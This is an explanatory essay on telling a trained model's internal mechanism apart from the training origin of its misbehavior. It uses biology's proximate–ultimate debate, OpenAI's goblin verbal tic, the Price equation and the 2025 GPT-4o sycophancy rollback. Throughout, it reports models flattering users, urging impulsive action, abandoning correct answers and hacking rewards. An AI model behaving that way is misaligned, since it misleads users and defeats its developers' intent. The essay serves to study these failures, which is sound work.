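# Proximate mechanism and origin in explanations of AI misbehavior

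## Proximate causes, origins and how a language model comes to behave as it does

AI misbehavior loosely means what AI systems do against the wishes of the people who build or use them. For example, a chatbot might flatter its user, a coding assistant might cheat on a test, a game-playing agent might pursue the wrong goal, or a model might answer a request it should refuse. Some explanations describe the behavior's proximate mechanism, which is the computation inside the trained model that produces it on a given input. Others describe its origin, which is the training objective, training data or architecture that gave the model that computation. Biologists have argued over a very similar distinction since the 1960s, and much of their argument also applies to AI.

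Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they plan to put their savings into a restaurant that will serve only cold soup, adds that they have never been so proud of anything, and asks for its opinion. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant and urges them to sign the lease. This is sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user or praise for them ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. Five people who know the system well could each give a different, true explanation of the chatbot's answer.

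1. Deployment: the company that runs the chatbot put a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, asking for an upbeat tone. Without that line the answer would have mentioned the rent.
2. Internal mechanism: as the model processed the message, it computed a signal that tracks how much the user likes the plan, and later steps of the computation turned that signal into praise.
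3. Data: the people who compared pairs of answers during training had more often marked the warmer answer as the better one.
4. Objective: training pushed the model toward answers that win such comparisons, and an answer can win without being right.
5. Architecture: the plan and the user's opinion of the plan enter the model as one stream of text, with no separate channel for evidence.

These explanations differ in how far back they trace the causal chain. They are compatible, but they lead to very different work, since acting on the first means editing a line of text and acting on the fourth means training the model again.

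### The distinction in biology

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) faced the same difficulty in explaining why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of August 25. He found four causes and thought them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues. Its physiology ties migration to day length, and the days had grown short enough. The fourth cause was a cold air mass that came through on August 25.

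The short days and the cold air are proximate causes in Mayr's terms, because they act immediately on the individual bird. The winter famine and the genes are ultimate causes, which shaped the bird through thousands of generations of natural selection. Mayr held that a complete understanding needs both, and that biologists had often argued needlessly because one side gave one kind of answer when the other wanted the other kind. In his example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Jacques Loeb, a physiologist, countered that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any age, which is true but doesn't contradict the earlier explanation.

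In the soup restaurant case, the upbeat line in the system prompt corresponds to the cold air mass in Mayr's example, and the signal that tracks the user's enthusiasm corresponds to the bird's physiology. The model's training data, objective and architecture correspond to the bird's evolutionary history.

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded Mayr's two questions into four in 1963. Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges them in a square. Two are proximate questions, about a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual, and two are evolutionary questions, about its evolutionary history and its effect on fitness. A full explanation of fever covers the machinery that detects the relevant cues and raises body temperature, how that machinery develops in a person, its evolutionary history, and the advantage it gave.

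In 2019, the computational social scientist Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues, from fields including robotics and anthropology, published "Machine behaviour" in *Nature*. They used Tinbergen's questions as their model and called for a science that studies machines from the outside, as field biologists study birds. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan described a hypothetical case that shows why this is needed. Self-driving cars have eliminated 90 percent of fatal accidents, but one carmaker's vehicles kill far fewer passengers than the others and twice as many pedestrians. Engineers who certify each car against a benchmark would never notice the difference. Researchers have to establish what a system does before they can explain it, and to do that they must decide what counts as behavior. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some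 studies of language models count only the final output, while others include the intermediate steps.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, restate the four questions for people who study the insides of AI models. In their version, mechanism covers whatever inside the machine causes the behavior, and development covers the engineering methods that produced the behavior, such as datasets and architecture. Evolution covers the incentives, including market forces, that shaped the dominant kinds of model, and function covers the purpose a machine serves.

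Nesse's square puts an individual's development on the proximate side, but a language model's training belongs with its origin, because training combines two processes that are separate in biology. It keeps changes that improve a score and discards the rest, as natural selection does, but it also happens to the same individual that is later deployed, as development does. The natural dividing line is therefore the end of training, with everything that shaped the model before then counted as origin and everything the finished model computes afterwards counted as mechanism.

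### The making of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are the model's activations. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same.

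Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ. For that token and each earlier one, at position j, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The head then computes a score qᵢ·kⱼ for each position j, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to token i's vector. A head can therefore move information about the user's declaration of pride from the middle of a message to the position where the answer begins. The layer's feed-forward blocks then transform each token's vector separately.

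A model's architecture determines which computations it can perform and which it learns easily, but little about how it behaves, because an untrained transformer produces noise. Mayr's comparison of two birds illustrates this. A young cowbird raised in a warbler's nest seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one, whereas a gosling follows the first moving thing it meets. A transformer is like the gosling in that its behavior depends mostly on what it encounters in training.

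In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each token, penalize it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. The data, including the flattery, bluffing and bad advice that people have written down, are one cause of the model's behavior, and the first objective, prediction, is another. The effects of this objective last beyond pretraining, and as an example, He and colleagues cite work by McCoy and colleagues (2023) on simple ciphers. In that case, it helps to think of the model as producing words that are probable given its training data, and searching for an abstract cipher-decoding circuit may be misguided.

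In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further to imitate example responses, usually with the same penalty as before, and learns to respond like an assistant. Its behavior now also depends on which examples were selected, including who wrote them and what they left out.

Preference training uses pairs of responses of which one carries a mark as the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r, so that marked responses tend to score higher. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. If one regards the model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, the ideal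 outcome of both methods has the same form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model. Suppose the old model praised the soup restaurant 20 percent of the time and otherwise gave a frank answer, that praise scores one point higher than frankness, and that β is 0.5. The odds of praise rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, so the new model praises the restaurant 65 percent of the time. The old probability came from pretraining and fine-tuning, while the score came from the raters through the reward model. It makes little sense to ask which of the two produced the 65 percent, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the score.

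The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as programs that must pass tests or mathematics problems with known answers. The model makes many attempts without being shown how to do the task, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker thus becomes a cause of the model's behavior, as does any gap between what it measures and what its designers intended. Such a gap allows reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Because the model trains on its own attempts, its existing habits influence which habits it picks up next.

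A model's weights usually stay fixed during deployment, while the system prompt, conversation history, memory, tools and filters vary. These conditions determine which of the model's computations run and whether the result reaches anyone, but they don't give the model any new computations.

### How to test a causal claim

Lauren Ross and James Woodward set out a widely used criterion for causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. Pounding an almond changes its color, but it also changes nearly everything else about the almond, so it is a poor way to study color. Each depth of explanation has its own kind of intervention, and at each depth an intervention can change too many other things to isolate the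 cause.

At the level of deployment, an investigator can delete the upbeat line from the prompt and leave the rest unchanged. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, the investigator generates a few hundred answers with the line and a few hundred without it, then compares how often each set contains unearned praise. The experiment requires few resources, and anyone with access to the model can run it.

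Researchers can test a claim about the internal mechanism by altering the model's activations. Steering means adding a vector v to the activations h at some layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over inputs on which the model flatters, then subtract their average over matched inputs on which it doesn't. If adding v produces flattery and subtracting it produces candor, the direction v has a causal role. Ablation means removing one component to see what it contributes, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average value. Researchers also use "ablation" to mean deleting a line of a prompt.

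Steering and ablation can both mislead. Ross and Woodward use Hooke's law as an example of a causal relationship that holds only within a limited range, since a spring stretched too far breaks. Steering has a similar limit. A large enough α turns any model's output into gibberish, and flattery then drops only because the text no longer makes sense. Ablation can instead miss a component that contributes to the behavior, because other heads may take over the work of the one removed. Finding the component is also only part of an explanation. He et al. borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, by what algorithm, and in which physical parts. They find that much research on the insides of models has concentrated on the parts.

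To test whether data, objective or architecture caused a behavior, researchers need to retrain the model with only that factor changed. This is the most expensive test, and hardly anyone outside the developer can afford it for the largest models, so researchers often retrain a small model or repeat only the last stage of training. Comparing a model before and after a whole stage is cheaper but gives weaker evidence, because data and objective usually change together. In an older example from image recognition, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed networks pictures with mismatched shape and texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and found that the networks relied more on texture than on shape. Their work also suggested a training method to reduce this bias. Later work pointed to the training data rather than the architecture as its source.

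Like a drug trial, a retraining experiment can show beyond reasonable doubt that a dataset makes a model sycophantic without showing how. An ablation can identify the mechanism behind the sycophancy but leave unexplained where that mechanism came from.

### Comparing true causes

If all five explanations of the soup answer are true, preferring one requires some further reason. Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection, as Ross notes in *Explanation in Biology*. Woodward has proposed three standards for comparing causes that have already passed the test of intervention.

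A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it holds when background conditions change. The relationship between smoking and lung cancer is stable because smoking causes lung cancer in people of different ages, with different diets and in different surroundings. The link between the upbeat line and the praise may be much less stable. It could disappear in a longer conversation, or when the company switches to next year's model. If raters' preference for warm answers makes model after model more flattering, in several languages and on many subjects, that preference is the more stable cause.

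A proportional explanation describes the cause at the right level of detail. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward discusses the well-known example of Sophie, a pigeon who pecks at red targets and no others. If she pecks at a scarlet target, it is better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Similarly, suppose a model abandons a correct medical answer when the user claims to be a cardiologist. If a claim to be a nurse or a pharmacist has the same effect, then "cardiologist" is too narrow, and the cause is claimed expertise. By this standard, more detail does not always make an explanation better. A complete list of the activations behind one flattering answer would be accurate, but it would apply to hardly any other answer.

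Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. In Woodward's example, a radio's power switch only decides between sound and silence, while the tuning dial selects the station. One can measure specificity in bits, as the mutual information between the setting someone gives the cause and the resulting effect. With eight stations and every combination of settings equally likely, the switch has a specificity of 1 bit and the dial 1.5 bits. The dial's specificity is 3 bits when the radio is on and zero when it is off.

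Sycophancy can have the same structure. If eight users state eight different opinions, a thoroughly sycophantic model will endorse all eight. The stated opinion is the dial that sets which view the model endorses, and preference training is the switch, if that is what makes the model echo opinions in the first place. By Woodward's standard the opinion is the more specific cause, but a developer who wants to stop the echoing would change the training, since asking users to have no opinions is impractical. A cause can also be specific in the sense that it has few other effects, which matters whenever someone intervenes. If an ablation removes flattery but also stops the model from conceding that a user has caught a real mistake, it has targeted something too broad.

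### Do causes run in loops?

The best-known objection to Mayr comes from Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*. They grant that his distinction suits bird migration, because the seasons do not depend on what warblers do. Many other cases lack this independence. The peacock's tail evolved because peahens prefer it, and the preference evolved along with the tail, so the ultimate cause of the tail includes a psychological process in individual peahens. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil then exerts selection on later earthworms. Causation in such cases is reciprocal, because proximate mechanisms help produce the selection that shapes them. A biologist who leaves these mechanisms out of an evolutionary explanation will get the evolution wrong.

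Language models have loops of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, and its outputs can end up in the training data of its successors. This raises the question of whether mechanism and origin can be kept separate.

Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, answer that Laland's group relies on the distinction it attacks, and that existing theory had already accounted for the group's examples. One cannot say that a proximate mechanism became a source of selection without using both ideas. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, in *More on how and why*, accept that Mayr's separation of "how" from "why" questions "retains explanatory value today", but object to the belief that development has no bearing on evolution. Kolja Ehrenstein goes further in a book chapter on the distinction, and the book's reviewer for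 the British Society for the Philosophy of Science thinks the chapter does a good job of showing that the distinction is incoherent.

The distinction is most defensible as a way to sort questions rather than events. A peahen's choice of mate, for example, can help explain both how she picks a mate and why peacocks have long tails. The sorting is easier with language models than in biology, because developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. For any one copy, we can separate the question of what it computes on a given input from the question of how it came to compute that. An output from an earlier copy can be part of that copy's mechanism and part of a later copy's origin. This isn't circular, because each cause still comes before its effect. But Laland's group is right that when a model learns from its own behavior, nobody can give its full origin without describing the mechanisms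 it had along the way.

### Prediction and repair

A true explanation may still be useless. Woodward's standards compare causes but do not show whether knowing those causes has helped anyone. Two further tests, prediction and repair, do show this. An explanation passes the prediction test if people used it to predict a failure, or the direction of a change, before anyone had observed it. It passes the repair test if acting on it reduced the failure, including in forms that nobody had used to design the repair.

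Mayr would have objected to the first test. He wrote that natural selection explains a great deal but predicts very little, though physicists might treat prediction as the standard for a causal explanation. He also showed how much prediction one can reasonably ask for. When two species of flour beetle share a container of flour, one always displaces the other. *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials at 34 °C and 70 percent humidity, while *T. confusum* won all 20 at 24 °C and 30 percent. At 29 °C and 70 percent, *castaneum* won 55 of 66, so the conditions made its victory likely but not certain in any one container. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so we should judge predictions about them with the same leniency. A correct forecast that flattery will become more frequent counts as a prediction even if it doesn't identify particular answers, but an explanation that someone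 fits to the failure afterwards does not.

The clause about other forms is the most important part of the second test, because a repair may change only the form a behavior takes. Suppose the soup chatbot's developers ban the word "brilliant", and the chatbot calls the next restaurant plan "visionary" instead. If they delete the upbeat line, and unearned praise becomes rarer for poems and tax schemes as well as restaurants, the explanation from deployment passes the test, even though it is shallow. A repair can also succeed for the wrong reason. Steering that makes every answer curt will reduce praise even if the steering vector has nothing to do with flattery, so it matters what else changed. An explanation can fail both tests and still be true. The plan and the user's pride did reach the model in a single stream of text, but the same is true of every frank answer the model has ever given,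 so nobody could have used that fact to predict the flattery.

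## A verbal habit traced to its reward in OpenAI's models

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The habit did little harm, but it is a useful case because OpenAI traced it from a setting that users could choose to a reward signal in training, then tried to fix it at three levels. OpenAI describes the case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

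Goblins are an example of a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. The review also covers better-known tics, such as the words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts. Preference training is a plausible cause of those, but nobody has settled how it produces them.

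### From a word count to a reward signal

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. Both words were still rare, and OpenAI was not greatly alarmed.

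Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT users could pick a personality, and the system prompt for one called "Nerdy" described a playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

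The goblins described so far may have appeared only because the prompt asked for playful language, or because people who choose a nerdy chatbot bring up different subjects. But the count kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt personalities. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2 percent of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher.

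The goblins in conversations without the Nerdy prompt still needed explaining, because training had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the two words during training, with and without the prompt. Their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and the company concluded that the habit had transferred.

It also proposed a feedback loop in which the reward makes creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them makes the model use the words even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

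Just before this account appeared, people outside the company were guessing at the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from that week, quotes the writer Scott Alexander's guess that a couple of human raters had loved the imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. The post doubts this, based on an hour of small experiments. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and ten conversations about fantasy contained no goblins either. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for one personality, not to a few raters' tastes, so Alexander was right to look to the reward. The experiments mostly asked for single words, but the habit involved metaphors, which don't fit in a one-word answer.

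### Repairs at three depths

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it changed only the deployment conditions, so it took effect on a model already in use. This could remove the two-thirds of mentions that came from Nerdy conversations, but it did not change the model's weights. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

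Two other repairs changed the training itself. OpenAI removed the reward signal, which changed the objective, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Without the signal, future training no longer encourages the words, but models that have finished training keep the habit, and the examples they wrote still contain the words. The filter can catch those examples if the right words are on its list. A list that included "frog" would mostly discard good data.

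Both came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the developer prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the wording, which forbids mentioning goblins, trolls, raccoons, pigeons, or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction works only where that prompt is used. LM Arena, a service where people compare models, had no such instruction and confirmed the rise in creature words from its own traffic.

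OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, which makes it easy to test the effect of those lines. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports cruder experiments that compared the whole Codex prompt with no prompt. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. A prompt can evidently change a model's views on goblins as well as how often it mentions them, but this comparison cannot identify which line was responsible.

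OpenAI published its account too early to show whether the deeper repairs worked on later models. Wu and colleagues searched for evidence up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases.

### Correlation and controlled experiments

OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence for the origin is correlational. Outputs with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in general, and not because of the word itself. An easy test would be to replace "goblin" with "glitch" in a few thousand outputs and score them again. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt is consistent with transfer, but also with some other reward that applied in both cases. The goblins found in the fine-tuning data show that the feedback loop was possible, but not how much it contributed.

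Other researchers have studied similar steps in controlled experiments on much smaller models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the language model that scored outputs during training, giving a bonus for specific words. The model in training began exploiting the bonus at around step 116. It ended with a score of 27.3 percent on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 percent for a model trained without the bonus. A bonus for self-praise had a similar effect, but only at about step 478. Early in training, the favored words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared mostly in bad ones. This difference apparently led the model to exploit the word bonus sooner.

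The evidence on transfer is more mixed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model under one of 15 system prompts, using answers that contained the word "goblin". This was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the habit directly instead of rewarding it. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60 percent of answers under that prompt and 51 percent under others. But when the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

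This fits poorly with OpenAI's account, unless something else, possibly fine-tuning data, helped the goblin mentions spread. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, and then again under other personas, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. They also tested a fix that adds a penalty to the training objective for changing the model's answers when it has no system prompt. In Llama trained as a helpful assistant, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 51 percent to 6 percent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

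Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models train on their predecessors' outputs. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and repeated the training over many cycles. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents for their successors, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew much more reliably when the same model continued from cycle to cycle and preference training marked its own recent outputs as better. Reused outputs could therefore have carried the goblin habit into GPT-5.5, but the habit probably would not have grown without a reward or preference.

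### The Price equation for training

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for a language model in training. Each member of their population is a prompt x paired with an output a, and its frequency is the pair's probability Prₜ(x, a) at training step t.

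Let sₜ(x, a) measure how much of the trait a pair has, for example 1 if the output mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's average level is then

Tₜ = Eₜ[sₜ] = Σ Prₜ(x, a) · sₜ(x, a)

where Eₜ means the average over the model's outputs at step t. An update changes the probability of each pair by some factor, ω = Prₜ₊₁ / Prₜ. If no output starts with a probability of zero and then gains some, the average of ω over the old outputs is exactly 1, since the new probabilities must also sum to one. The average of any quantity after the update equals the old average of ω times that quantity. Writing Δs for sₜ₊₁ − sₜ, the change in the trait's level is

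ΔT = Eₜ₊₁[sₜ₊₁] − Eₜ[sₜ]

= Eₜ[ω · sₜ₊₁] − Eₜ[sₜ]

= Eₜ[ω · sₜ] − Eₜ[sₜ] + Eₜ[ω · Δs]

= Covₜ(ω, sₜ) + Eₜ[ω · Δs]

The last line uses the definition of covariance, Eₜ[ω · sₜ] − Eₜ[ω] · Eₜ[sₜ], and the fact that Eₜ[ω] = 1. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update tends to make outputs with more of the trait more probable. The transmission term covers changes in the trait score of the same prompt and output. For a word, this term is zero, because a text that mentions a goblin does so whichever copy of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait inside the model, since training may change the activations that a given text produces.

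Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trait appears in 10 percent of outputs and each update multiplies its odds by 1.3. The first update raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.144, which is a share of 12.6 percent. In this update ω is 1.262 for outputs with the trait and 0.971 for the others, and the covariance is 0.1 × 1.262 − 0.1, or about 0.026, which matches the rise of 2.6 percentage points. After ten updates the odds are about 1.53 and the share is about 60 percent. Although the multiplier stays the same, the share grows by about 6.5 points per update when it is near one half. A habit under steady selection can therefore look minor for a while and then appear to spread suddenly.

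The reward enters the equation only through ω, so a trait can spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to occur in outputs that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking and compare it to the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected them only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. A matching covariance result exists for sycophancy in preference training.

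If the Nerdy reward responded to playfulness, the word "goblin" spread because it tended to appear in playful outputs. The reward may instead have responded to the word itself. The equation gives the same growth in both cases, but the difference matters for repair, because a reward for playfulness could still promote some other whimsical expression after creature words were filtered out. The equation also helps explain the results of Roe and colleagues. A model that imitates a fair sample of its own outputs does not systematically favor those with the trait, so the covariance is zero on average. Preference training that favors trait-heavy outputs makes it positive.

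### What the equation can forecast

In their first language-model experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. The prompt also contained a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer. Only correct answers earned reward, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 percent of the time. They then tested the model with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint named that option than when the hint named a different wrong option. This measure is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for one that always copies them.

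A random guess is right 25 percent of the time, so copying hints that are right no more often than that earns no more reward than guessing. With hints right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints in training, the final measure stayed near zero. With hints right 50 percent of the time, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75 percent and two of three at 90 percent. Selection produced sycophancy even though the reward depended only on correctness. Averaged over runs, the estimate from the Price equation came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

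The second experiment tracked features in Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on mathematics word problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked five features that correlated positively with reward before training, five that correlated negatively and five with almost no correlation. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. Over 20 updates, the positive features generally rose and the negative ones fell. Both leveled off after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

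These close matches are less impressive than they look, because the Price equation follows from the definitions and its two sides must agree given enough samples. Calculating ω also requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future training. A forecast would require a further theory of how ω changes as the model learns. The hint experiment shows how hard that could be, since runs with equally reliable hints ended in opposite behavior.

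Still, the features' initial correlation with reward did predict the general direction of change. Before a long training run, developers could similarly check for traits that already go along with high reward. But a trait must first occur. Wang and colleagues found two settings in which a biased reward produced no reward hacking, and they suspect that the favored behavior was too rare for the model to discover. Developers must also choose which traits to measure, and OpenAI added "goblin" to its list only because a researcher had happened to see a few uses of the word.

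## Sycophancy explained by training

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people then used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

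*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2, 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new signal had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

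Nobody caught the sycophancy before launch. The standard evaluations looked good, and none of those required for launch measured it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. Their approval was much the same kind of signal as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the model had just been trained on, so it was a poor check on the model.

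OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The rollback undid every change at once, so it confirms that something in the update caused the flattery, but not that the thumbs signal did.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The suspicion that human feedback causes sycophancy was already a few years old when Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one test, they asked factual questions and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

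All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers examined some of that feedback, using 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses.

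The researchers next tested whether the reward model behind Claude 2 scored an answer higher for correcting a user's misconception or for convincingly agreeing with it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually good because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with the help of another reward model. The 95 percent figure therefore shows how this reward model would score such answers if training ever produced them, and is only weak evidence of how it scores ordinary answers.

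Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two forms of sycophancy declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly gave warmer feedback on arguments the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contributed.

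A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted users' claims by validity before looking at which responses people had preferred. In three datasets of human choices, people chose the more agreeable response more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this margin came from cases where the user was right. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results differed by dataset. The margin was 23.4 points in favor of agreement in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The bias thus depends on who does the rating and what they think the task is, which makes "human feedback" too broad a name for the cause.

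### The dispute over base models

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, followed by a question on which people disagree. Large base models, which had only been through pretraining, already sided with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. This conflicts with the explanation that preference training causes sycophancy, which predicts that base models should show little of it. The team thought the result worrying but perhaps to be expected, because internet discussions often take place between people with similar views.

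The blogger nostalgebraist found this startling, because a base model only continues text and nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant is a yes-man. In a 2023 post, *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance, while some of the models with further training agreed far more often. Perez suggested that the two teams had computed the score differently, and another commenter noticed that the prompt was worded differently. Nostalgebraist tried both changes, and davinci's score rose only to 56.7 percent after the second. The discrepancy between the two companies' models remained unexplained.

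Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such studies have confused how firmly a model holds its answer with how far the user's claim moves it. The model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the lead, and the answer flips to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1.5 and flips under a push of 2. If later training raises the lead to 4 and leaves the push at 2, the model keeps its answer, and anyone who counts only flips will wrongly conclude that training stopped the user's claim from influencing it.

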